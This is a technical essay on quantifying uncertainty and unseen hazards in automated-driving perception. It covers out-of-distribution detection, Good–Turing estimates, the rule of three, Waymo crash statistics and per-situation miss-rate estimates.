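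Even a high value can only suggest the cause of the uncertainty, not prove it. In the ImageNet tests, high mutual information (the epistemic measure) usually came with high average entropy (the aleatoric measure), so an analyst who saw only the first could easily have ordered more images of objects that were just blurred. Looking at both measures helps, but an analyst should be wary of a method whose two measures rank the objects in nearly the same order.

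The analyst can test a label by trying the remedy it implies. If the mutual information is high for wheelchair users at night, the developers can retrain the networks on more recordings of them, then check on separate recordings whether the mutual information falls and the detector misses fewer people. If the average entropy is high, they can measure additional features, for example with another sensor, as *JUCAL* (2026) suggests. In the assurance argument, a change in the miss rate is much stronger evidence than a change in either uncertainty measure. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable guide to whether to trust the model.

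## Whether unseen kinds of object and scene can be detected or counted

An object missing from the training data creates three separate problems. The car has to notice it in time to react, the developers have to find out from recordings which conditions their analysis left out, and the assurance argument requires an estimate of how much remains unseen. Solving one doesn't solve the others. A car can steer round a sofa that has fallen off a lorry without its developers learning that their analysis left out such objects, and a manufacturer can estimate how often new kinds of object turn up even if it has no detector that recognises them.

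### What counts as unfamiliar

Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection are overlapping terms for methods that detect unfamiliar objects or scenes. Open-set recognition allows a classifier to label an object as unknown instead of assigning it to one of the listed classes. Out-of-distribution detection flags any input unlike the training data, whatever its class. For a detector trained only in summer, a snow-covered car is out of distribution even though "car" is a listed class. A kangaroo on a sunny day is an unknown object if the list has no kangaroo class, even if the rest of the image is ordinary.

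In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) point out that some researchers define "out of distribution" by missing classes and others by distance from the training data. They suggest that inputs just outside the training data are more likely to reflect a shortage of data, while inputs far outside are more likely to differ in meaning, for example by belonging to no listed class. This resembles the distinction between epistemic and ontological uncertainty, but there is no natural distance at which one becomes the other.

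Distance from the training data can also mislead. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman describes a system trained on dry and wet roads. A frozen road is far from both, but a damp road lies between them, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as dry or wet. Koopman also describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or near construction sites. The system would have seen people and the colour yellow before, but the combination was new to it.

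### A threshold meets new classes

Most detection methods score how familiar an object looks and flag it if the score is too low. *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving* (Hammam, 2026) uses the sum of the evidence counts from evidential deep learning as the score, so an object with a low total is flagged as unfamiliar whatever its class probabilities. Hammam applies this to a single front camera and reports that the system identifies unfamiliar objects effectively without becoming less accurate on familiar ones.

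Hammam also notes that ordinary networks may miss an object of an unseen kind or assign it to a familiar class with high certainty. A certainty threshold is little help in either case.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, tested a simpler score, the detector's own confidence. They collected images of 49 kinds of object in the driving simulator CARLA and trained a detector on 38 of them. Of the other 11 kinds, five appeared in a validation set and six appeared only in the test set. They used the validation set to choose a confidence threshold of 0.8, which gave the highest sum of two shares, the share of unknown objects below the threshold and the share of known objects above it.

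| Image set | Known objects accepted | Unknown objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Validation (used to choose the threshold) | 83% | 71% |
| Test (six new unknown kinds) | 89% | 61% |

The detector therefore accepted 39% of the unknown objects in the test set as familiar. Chen and colleagues had expected some decline, since they chose the threshold without these classes. The detector may also have been more confident on the test images, which would explain why it accepted more known objects as well. Each set had only five or six unknown kinds, so one unusually easy or hard kind could shift the result. Real streets are probably harder, because the researchers removed hidden and partly visible objects from their data.

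False alarms may be an even bigger obstacle. Suppose one object in 1,000 on a real street is of an unknown kind and the detector performs as it did in the test. Of 100,000 objects, 100 are unknown, and the detector flags 61 of them. It also wrongly flags 11% of the 99,900 known objects, or about 11,000, so only about one flag in 180 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one known object in 1,600.

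A car cannot brake for every flag, so Chen and colleagues designed a system to ignore flags that don't matter for driving. It simulates several plausible versions of the scene and calculates how much the planned path would improve if the true version were known. If the path would hardly change, the car continues without requesting help.

Eilers and colleagues similarly require, for a safety argument, that an out-of-distribution detector find novelty that increases risk, accurately and early enough for the system to reach a safe state. In their experiments, an ensemble of agents moves around a simulated grid. The agents may disagree because they have reached something unfamiliar or because two routes are equally good. The researchers therefore subtract the disagreement found in the most similar familiar situation, so that a harmless choice between left and right is not mistaken for missing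 knowledge.

### Asking only whether space is occupied

A class-free method divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each one is free or occupied, without using a list of classes. Lidar suits this task because an echo from above the road surface usually means that something is there. A network can also learn the task from camera images, with lidar scans providing the correct answers. The method can detect a sofa, a kangaroo or a person in a lion costume because they all occupy space, so the developers don't have to think of any of them in advance.

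In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, a car took longer to finish a route when it had to avoid objects without knowing their classes. The route was about 110 metres long and passed seven vehicles and four unknown objects (two traffic cones, a barrier and a rubbish bin). Without outside help, the car treated the unknown objects as obstacles, went round them and finished in 25.9 seconds. With help in identifying them, it finished in 22.4 seconds. However, this result comes from a single route, driven at 6 metres per second past stationary objects, and the car's detector had to find the objects before the car could avoid them.

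Small objects on fast roads are much harder to find. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are about 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so an object 20 centimetres high can fall between them. The lidar is certain to hit the object only within about 57 metres. A car travelling at 130 km/h needs about 109 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, even with no reaction time. At 50 km/h it needs only about 16 metres, so the same lidar is much more useful in town.

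Class-free detection is a good defence against hitting an unknown object that is already in the way, but it is much less helpful for unfamiliar scenes, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Some hazards, such as a missing manhole cover or a sheet of ice, don't occupy space that it could detect, and the planner still needs an object's class to predict how it will move.

### Models that know more names

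Large vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text, can name far more things than a detector with a fixed list. The web has plenty of pictures of kangaroos, motorised tricycles and people in lion costumes, so such a model would probably recognise all three. These models should therefore reduce the problem of unseen objects considerably.

Chen and colleagues use such a model in the cloud to decide whether the car should stay in its lane or move left or right. The car sends an image to this larger system when its own detector flags an object and the system's answer seems likely to improve the path. A more capable detector in the cloud identifies the objects. In the published examples, the cloud system recognised unknown objects, such as a rubbish bin and a vending machine, that the car's detector had boxed but could not label reliably.

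We can learn little from this about objects that are new to the cloud system, because the researchers had trained its detector on all 49 kinds. Its list of kinds was longer than the car detector's, but also fixed. Its training set contains 15,107 images, exactly as many as the car detector's training, validation and test sets combined, so it probably included the test images.

Recognising unknown objects also depends partly on the car's decision to ask for help, because it sends no request when it accepts an unknown object as familiar. If the car flags 61% of unknown objects and the cloud detector recognises 89% of those (its recall on known classes), the whole system recognises about 54%. The answer also has to arrive before the car reaches the object. Sending every image would remove the need for a flag, but Chen and colleagues consider constant use of a cloud model impractical because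 of the delay and computation involved.

Robotaxi companies that use remote human assistants have the same difficulty. Koopman calls determining when a robotaxi should request help "a huge technical challenge", because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

Another part of the problem is how objects are combined. In one of Koopman's examples, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, so the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. In a similar scene, a construction worker holds a pole with a stop sign on it, and the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. A vision-language model may well tell them apart, but testing whether it can name the objects would not show this.

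Large training sets also make it harder to test how a model handles unseen classes. Chen and colleagues could hold back 11 kinds of object because they controlled the detector's training data. A manufacturer that buys a model trained on billions of web images may not know what those images contain. If the model recognises a lion costume in a test, the manufacturer cannot easily tell whether the costume was new to the model or whether the training data included many like it.

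### Searching recordings for missing causes

After a drive, engineers have more time to compare the detector's output with human labels. Adee used this comparison to look for triggering conditions that experts had left out of their analysis. The case study used a test car with four roof-mounted lidars and a neural network trained to detect cars. A labelled car with no matching detection counted as a miss.

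Two lidar experts and two safety researchers took part in gathering the expert knowledge. The resulting causal network, a diagram of what influences what, linked misses to three conditions:

- the car is hidden behind something (occlusion)
- the car is partly outside the sensors' field of view (truncation)
- the road surface causes reflections

Reflections depended in turn on the lighting and on whether the road was wet, and both depended on the weather. Adee then split the data at random several times, each time using 80% to learn the network's probabilities and 20% to test them.

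The test identified cars whose outcome was surprising under the experts' network. For example, the network might give only a 3% chance that the lidar system would miss a fully visible car with no reflections or truncation. If the system missed such a car, Adee calculated the share of training cases with an outcome at least as improbable. If the share was below 5%, the case counted as surprising, and a scene qualified for review if more than 5% of its cases were surprising. On average, 3.68% of the test scenes qualified.

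Experts then looked at the selected scenes. In the test of misses, they attributed 29 scenes to chance and saw a possible new triggering condition in 33 (the thesis gives 33 in a table and 35 in the text). They suggested traffic density in 20 scenes, vehicle dimensions in 20, the way the data divided the road into lanes in 13, and vehicle activity, such as parked or moving, in 11. They noted cars loaded on a trailer in five scenes and found labelling errors in eight, so some of the surprises were due to labelling mistakes.

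Adee tested a suggested new condition by adding it to the network and repeating the search. If the condition explains the surprises, fewer scenes should remain surprising.

| Change to the network | Change in surprising scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
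| Type of road affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The experts concluded that traffic density may affect misses both directly and by hiding cars behind one another. When Adee corrected for traffic density, some of the risk estimates changed. In one zone around the car, the estimated probability of missing a largely hidden car rose from 0.79 to 0.95. If the developers had set a limit of 0.8 for that zone, they would have wrongly passed it based on the original estimate.

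The method therefore found an important omission from the causal network, but traffic density was hardly an unknown unknown. Adee tested only suggestions for which labels already existed, so whoever specified the labels must have thought of traffic density before the search began. By Gansch and Adee's broad definition of the model, this was not really a case of ontological uncertainty. Adee describes the search mainly as a way to reduce epistemic uncertainty, but notes that one could argue it also addresses ontological uncertainty.

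Cars on a trailer are closer to a real surprise, since they are ordinary cars in an unusual position, carried along the road. Adee could not test whether being on a trailer caused the misses, because the data had no label for it.

The search also depends on which objects are labelled. It counted only missed cars, so a missed kangaroo or sofa would not have appeared as an error. Engineers could label every obstacle instead, but the labellers would still have to notice each one.

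Adee acknowledges that the search can find only conditions that leave traces in the recordings. It used 199,645 data points from highways and 863 from urban roads, so it could reveal very little about urban traffic. (Elsewhere the thesis gives the size of the datasets as roughly 20,000 labelled instances, which doesn't match these figures.) Adee also warns that training and test data from the same place and time are often highly correlated, which makes results look too good. A condition present throughout the drives could look normal in both the training and test data.

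Finally, the experts had to recognise a cause when they saw it. Adee says that a scene attributed to chance may still have contained a new triggering condition, even if the experts could not suggest one. The method is best at picking out a small number of scenes for experts to examine, but it cannot show that their list of triggering conditions is complete.

### Estimating what has not appeared

Engineers can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how often unseen kinds of object will turn up, without knowing what those kinds are. Suppose they review 10,000 separate encounters with objects, sort the objects into kinds and find that 20 kinds appeared exactly once. The estimate is that 20 / 10,000, or 0.2%, of future encounters will involve a kind not in the record.

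If the order of the 10,000 encounters is arbitrary, any of them is equally likely to have been the latest. The latest encounter was of a new kind if that kind appears nowhere else in the record. This is true of exactly 20 encounters, so the chance that the latest was of a new kind is 20 in 10,000. The chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind should be about the same.

The algebra gives the same result. Let *p* be the probability that an encounter involves a particular kind, and let *N* be the number of encounters so far. The probability that this kind has not appeared yet but appears next is *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected probability that the next object is of an unseen kind:

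*U*(*N*) = sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ

A kind can appear exactly once in *N* different positions, so the expected number of kinds that appear once is:

*S*(*N*) = sum of *Np*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹

*S*(*N*) divided by *N* equals *U*(*N* − 1), the expected probability of a surprise after *N* − 1 encounters. When *N* is 10,000, the difference between *U*(*N* − 1) and *U*(*N*) is negligible.

The calculation doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common they are. This is an advantage over the Dirichlet process, for which the analyst must choose *α*, the expected variety. The two methods agree if *α* is 20, since 20 / (20 + 10,000) is also about 0.2%. The estimate is still uncertain because it is based on only 20 kinds. If another 10 kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.08% to 0.32%.

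The main assumption is that past and future encounters are independent draws from the same traffic. A record from summer weekdays may contain no sledges or carnival costumes, and an estimate based on it won't allow for them. Encounters also come in clusters, even within one season. A single parade could add 30 people in lion costumes to the record in ten minutes, and the costume would then not count as a kind seen once, even though the car had met it on only one occasion.

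Engineers therefore have to define an encounter carefully. An object visible for three seconds appears in 30 frames from a camera running at 10 frames per second. If every frame counted as an encounter, almost no kind would appear only once, and the estimate would fall close to zero even though unseen kinds were just as likely to appear.

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a kind. A lion costume and a bear costume are one kind that appeared twice if reviewers group all animal costumes together, or two kinds that appeared once each if they don't. The finer classification gives a higher estimate. For a safety argument, it makes sense to separate kinds that the detector handles differently, but the developers may not know which those are.

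The estimate does not identify the unseen kinds or measure how much harm they could cause. Engineers can partly work around this by applying the same calculation to dangerous kinds only. If 3 of the 20 kinds seen once were dangerous for the car, about 0.03% of future encounters should involve an unseen dangerous kind. But with only three cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.006% to 0.09%. Somebody also has to judge which kinds were dangerous.

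Even so, this is a much better basis for an "unknown" state than Gansch and Adee's illustrative 0.1. It also gives assessors a figure they can use to challenge a team that claims to understand its ODD but still encounters many new kinds of object.

### A long tail of rare surprises

Engineers can respond to each surprise by adding it to the training data or changing the system. Whether this makes the car much safer depends on how the remaining surprises are distributed. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds where a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and its developers test for a billion miles.

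In one world, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. Over a billion miles, the developers see about 1,000 surprises, roughly 10 of each kind, and with luck they fix them all. In the other world, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. The developers again see about 1,000 surprises over a billion miles, but nearly all are of different kinds, and 99% of the kinds never appear. Even if every fix works, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

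Koopman calls the second kind of distribution a heavy tail. Each surprise is too rare to matter by itself, but together they account for a lot of risk. Koopman's 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* argues that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety simply by driving and fixing each failure. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements of real traffic, and the slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution".

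Developers can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell the two worlds apart. The table shows how many kinds of surprise they would expect to have seen exactly once.

| Test miles | Surprises | Seen once, if there are 100 kinds | Seen once, if there are 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 million | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0 | 990 |

After 10 million miles, the two worlds look almost identical. After 100 million, they are easy to tell apart, because most surprises in the simpler world are repeats. After a billion, the Good–Turing estimate of the share of future surprises that will be of an unseen kind is 99% in the heavy-tailed world and close to zero in the simpler one. The estimate is therefore consistent with Koopman's argument. Developers can use it to detect when fixing individual surprises is achieving very little, but only after a great many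 miles.

The argument also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. The 100,000 kinds might instead form 2,000 groups of 50, with one fix dealing with a whole group, as better detection of people in unusual clothing might deal with many costumes. The developers would then see about 39% of the groups in a billion miles, and the distance between surprises would rise to about 1.65 million miles. With groups of 1,000, there would be 100 separate problems, and the heavy-tailed world would become the easy one. Koopman accepts in his blog post that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help. Class-free obstacle detection is an attempt to do this on a large scale.

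There is reason to doubt that most surprises fall into such convenient groups. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical system with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a new problem. It puts the number of possible problems at 100⁶, or a trillion, but this counts the same six subsystems in every order and allows repeats. Choosing six different subsystems gives about 1.2 billion combinations, which is still far too many to find and fix one at a time, and a fix for one combination may do nothing for another.

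*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes the "pesticide paradox", in which developers fix faults until a system passes a set of tests. This removes the faults that those tests can find, but the system may still fail in situations that differ only slightly. If developers keep rerunning the same simulated crossings, a perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the system can handle other crossings.

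A fix may also fail to remove the surprise that prompted it. In the more recent essay, Koopman points to a WIRED article from March 2026 about a school district that tried to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. According to the headline, the effort didn't work, even though school buses are common and familiar. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning is the cause, because when one network learns to drive directly from sensor data, it can be hard to work out which training data would correct an unwanted behavior.

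Koopman expects that developers will always miss some surprises, and argues that the useful question is whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. The car would also need to detect when it is facing a surprise, so that it can stay safe in a situation it was not trained for.

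## How far more data reduces epistemic uncertainty

Once developers know about a kind of situation, such as pedestrians at dusk, they can use more recordings of it to train a better detector or to estimate the detector's miss rate more precisely. They shouldn't use the same recording for both, because a network usually does better on images it was trained on than on new ones.

Nobody can calculate in advance how much a network will improve with training, but the gain in precision from testing follows from simple statistics.

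### The rule of three

Suppose a detector has an unknown miss rate *p*, and engineers test it on *n* independent encounters with pedestrians. The probability that it detects every pedestrian is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does detect them all, the engineers can rule out any miss rate that would have made this result very unlikely. At 95% confidence, the highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

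(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The rule of three lets engineers claim with 95% confidence that a detector's miss rate is at most 0.1% if it finds all of 3,000 pedestrians in a test. The 95% means that a detector with a higher miss rate would find all 3,000 less than 5% of the time, not that the miss rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%.

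To support an upper bound on the miss rate that is ten times lower, engineers need ten times as many pedestrians, and they need more if the sensor misses even one. With one miss, they need about 4,700 pedestrians to support a bound of 0.1%. The bound is also higher than a best estimate. For a sensor that had missed none of 1,000 pedestrians, BMW's formula gave a miss rate of about 0.1%, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%.

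### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the same calculation to estimate how many miles driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

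These distances are lower bounds because they assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars with the human fatality rate would have to drive before researchers could measure that rate to within 20%. They would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety before release by test driving alone. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that accurate measurement may be impossible until a great many of these vehicles are on the road, when the public is already exposed to the risk.

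*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls this problem the "approval trap" and avoids it by testing components separately. Its three-sensor estimate of about 11 failures in a million needed only 1,000 pedestrian encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure, or about 100 times as much data.

This reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. If some condition made two of them fail together in one encounter in 10,000, the car would fail about ten times as often as estimated, yet the condition would have only a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 encounters. Ruling it out by testing would take 30,000 encounters by the rule of three, so much of the reduction would be lost. Engineers can also look for physical reasons why sensors might fail together, which requires less testing but works only if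 someone thinks of the right reason.

### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo reports that its commercial fleet drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities up to June 2026. The table compares this with its report from one quarter earlier.

| | Up to March 2026 | Up to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 220.6 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 6 | 7 |
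| Expected for human drivers | 81 | 93 |
| Reduction | 93% | 93% |
| 95% interval for the reduction | 84% to 97% | 84% to 97% |

(The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crash count but treat the human figure as exact.)

The extra 50 million miles barely changed the interval because they added only one crash. The average was also already stable, since Waymo had found a 92% reduction over 56.7 million miles. Measuring Waymo's rate of pedestrian injuries to within 20% would take about 96 such crashes, or about 3.7 billion miles at the present rate. As Kalra and Paddock observed, the crash rate of a safer car is harder to measure. But showing that the cars do better than human drivers needs much less precision, because the difference between 7 crashes and 93 is so large.

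Waymo estimated the 93 from police-reported crashes and the mileage of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gave more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since dense districts usually have more crashes. It also raised the number of injury crashes, because the federal regulator estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the expected number would be about 63 and the reduction 89%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of fault, using reports it must file with the regulator.

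Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge fatal crashes separately. At the national rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so even a record of zero would fall just short of 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes motorways, trucks and motorcycles.

The best independent check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where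 the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. Its president considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to comparing Waymo with an average driver. They argue that human drivers include distracted people in old cars, so the figures mainly show the benefits of automatic emergency braking. But in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Those drivers could still be drunk or distracted, however, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data for a local comparison with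 sober drivers.

Other criticisms concern where and how the cars drive. Quartz (2026) notes that they use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that they often travel between rides with no occupants who could be injured. This affects the overall injury figures but not the pedestrian figures, since an empty car can injure a pedestrian just as easily.

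### Why a good average can hide rare scenes

Infobae also reports Koopman's view that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases. Rare situations hardly affect an average, whatever the motive for publishing it.

A car might meet a person lying on an unlit road in heavy rain once every 50 million miles. In 271 million miles, the fleet would meet this scene about five times. If the cars handled it correctly every time, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate in that scene would still be 45%, or about 0.9 failures per 100 million miles. Even with this flawless record, the scene could therefore cause nearly as many deaths per mile as human drivers do in total, if every failure killed someone.

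Some driving conditions are missing from the data altogether. Waymo's five cities have no appreciable snowfall, so however many miles its cars drive in them, its record provides no direct evidence about pedestrians in snow. The rule of three cannot correct this, because it assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the test. Burton and Herd adapted four levels of uncertainty from Dow. The rule narrows an interval at the second level, but doubt about whether the miles are representative belongs to the third.

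### A separate estimate for each situation

*CUBICS*, a study that Benjamin Herd and two colleagues published in August 2026, splits the ODD into situations and estimates the detector's performance in each, rather than calculating a single average. A situation is a combination of conditions, such as rain, strong wind and night. If each of these three conditions has two possible values, there are eight situations.

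The estimates take the form of opinions in Subjective Logic. An opinion about a claim has a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to 1. For the claim "the detector misses a pedestrian", after *n* pedestrians, they are

belief = misses / (*n* + *W*)

disbelief = detections / (*n* + *W*)

uncertainty = *W* / (*n* + *W*)

*W* is a constant that determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. Its usual value here is 2, one for each possible outcome. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1, and it falls towards 0 as *n* grows. The expected miss rate is

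belief + base rate × uncertainty

The base rate is what the engineers assume before seeing any evidence, usually 0.5. With these values, the expected rate equals BMW's (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), but the opinion also records how much evidence that rate is based on.

Take a hypothetical detector that misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians on clear days and none of 8 on rainy nights.

| Situation | Pedestrians | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected miss rate | 95% upper bound |
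|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear days | 1,000 | 50 | 0.002 | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Rainy nights | 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 10% | 31% |
| Pooled | 1,008 | 50 | 0.002 | 5.0% | 6.2% |

(The bound for rainy nights solves the original equation exactly. The shortcut of 3 / *n* would give 37.5%, because it is accurate only for small miss rates.)

The developers know the detector's performance well on clear days but hardly at all on rainy nights, when the miss rate could plausibly be zero or close to a third. An engineer who saw only the pooled row would think that the developers knew the detector's performance well overall.

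The 10% also deserves caution because it comes entirely from the assumed base rate. With an uncertainty of 0.2, the expected miss rate depends heavily on that assumption. It would be 2% if the engineers had assumed a base rate of 0.1, and 18% if they had assumed 0.9. On clear days, the same change in base rate would move the estimate only from 5.0% to 5.2%.

### Results on real images

Herd and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with known failure rates. Over 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates for the eight situations converged on the true rates, though more uncertainty remained for the situations that occurred least often. This confirms that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold.

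They then trained YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, on 70,000 images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They tested it on another 10,000 images, grouped by weather and time of day. The results for people were as follows.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 34.7% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 35.0% |
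| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 41.9% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 75.0% |

The high miss rates count every labelled person equally, including people far away or mostly hidden. *CUBICS* acknowledges that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is much more serious. The table therefore shows where the detector performs worse, but it is a poor guide to how often the detector would endanger someone.

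The detector clearly performs badly in fog at dawn or dusk, where it missed 17 of 22 people. If these were independent cases, a 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 55% to 92%, well above the overall rate. *CUBICS* suggests restricting the car's use in these conditions or collecting more data. But it also lists fog as a case where detection "appears adequate" and only the uncertainty is high, which is hard to reconcile with so many misses. On these figures, the detector needs improvement as well as more testing.

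Herd and colleagues also combined the separate opinions into one estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs. The expected miss rate was again 34.7%, because the weights came from the same images, but the uncertainty was about 21 times higher than in the pooled estimate. By the formula for uncertainty, this corresponds to evidence from about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. Unlike the pooled estimate, the combined estimate accounts for limited evidence in rare situations and uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

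The main difficulty is the number of situations. An ODD with ten conditions, each with three possible values, has 59,049 combinations. To support a miss rate of 0.1% in every combination, engineers would need about 177 million independent encounters with pedestrians and no misses. *CUBICS* suggests models that share evidence between related situations, so that results from light rain could inform estimates for heavy rain. This would need less data, but the engineers would have to justify the assumed similarity.

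A finer division is still sometimes necessary. Misses may be more common among people in dark clothing at night, and situations defined only by weather and light would hide this, just as the pooled figure hides the results for rainy nights. The division also omits any condition the developers never thought of, so it cannot replace the estimates of unseen kinds in the previous section.

### Collecting the data that matters

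Knowing where the evidence is thin helps developers decide what to collect. In the BDD100K test, only about one labelled person in 1,120 appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Developers would need 353 more such people to match the number on rainy nights. If they collected data through ordinary driving, they would have to label about 395,000 more people to find those 353. If they sent cars out whenever morning fog was forecast, they might label only a few hundred. In either case, the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to about 0.005.

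Dataset coverage is better measured by combinations of conditions than by individual ones. The BDD100K test images include fog, night and trucks, but only one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. The plain miss rate for that combination is 100%, while *CUBICS* gives a miss rate of 67% with an uncertainty of 0.67. Neither figure is a sound basis for a decision, but the high uncertainty value shows that the second is unreliable.

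Active learning automates part of this choice. Developers run the current network on many unlabelled recordings, select the images on which its predictions are most uncertain, have people label them, and retrain the network, then repeat the process with the new version. The aim is to avoid paying for labels that would barely improve the network, such as those for another thousand images of people in coats on a sunny pavement.

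The gain from active learning depends on how well the network's uncertainty identifies the useful images. If one image in 1,000 shows a wheelchair user at night, labelling 2,000 random images yields about two of them. If such images make up 5% of those the network is most uncertain about, labelling 2,000 of those yields 100. But if the network classifies wheelchair users as parked bicycles with high confidence, they won't be among the uncertain images, and active learning may do worse than random selection.

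Images chosen this way are also unsuitable for estimating the overall miss rate, because the developers picked them for being difficult. A detector that misses 20% of the people in these images may miss 2% on ordinary roads. The developers need to test on a separate random sample or correct for how they selected the images.

Simulation can produce scenes that are too rare or dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about deaths, which the fleet's record cannot yet provide. However, the reconstructions cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause.

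A simulation is also useful only to the extent that it resembles real roads. If a detector misses 1% of simulated pedestrians but 3% of real ones, a million simulated crossings will produce a very narrow interval around 1%, which excludes the real rate. Smith and Ferrie found that networks can fail badly when moved between simulation and the real world. Engineers therefore need enough real recordings to check the simulation, ideally made in the conditions they want to simulate.

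### When more data stops helping

Large datasets often contain less evidence than their size suggests, because successive frames resemble each other. Suppose each pedestrian appears in 30 frames, and the detector's results in those frames have a correlation of 0.9. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent observations that clustered data are worth:

total frames / (1 + (frames per pedestrian − 1) × correlation)

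For 3,000 frames, the effective sample size is 3,000 / 27.1, or about 111. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the miss rate, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent frames would give. The 22 people in fog may also amount to fewer than 22 independent cases, since several could be in the same image. Driving on another day adds much more information than recording the same pedestrians at a higher frame rate, which adds almost none.

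Label errors limit how accurately a test can measure a detector's miss rate, however much data it uses. If 0.5% of the labelled "pedestrians" are really posts or shadows, a perfect detector will appear to miss 0.5% of pedestrians, so the uncorrected labels can't support a claim of a 0.1% miss rate. Missing labels are more dangerous, because if labellers and the detector overlook the same hard-to-see people, the test won't count them as misses.

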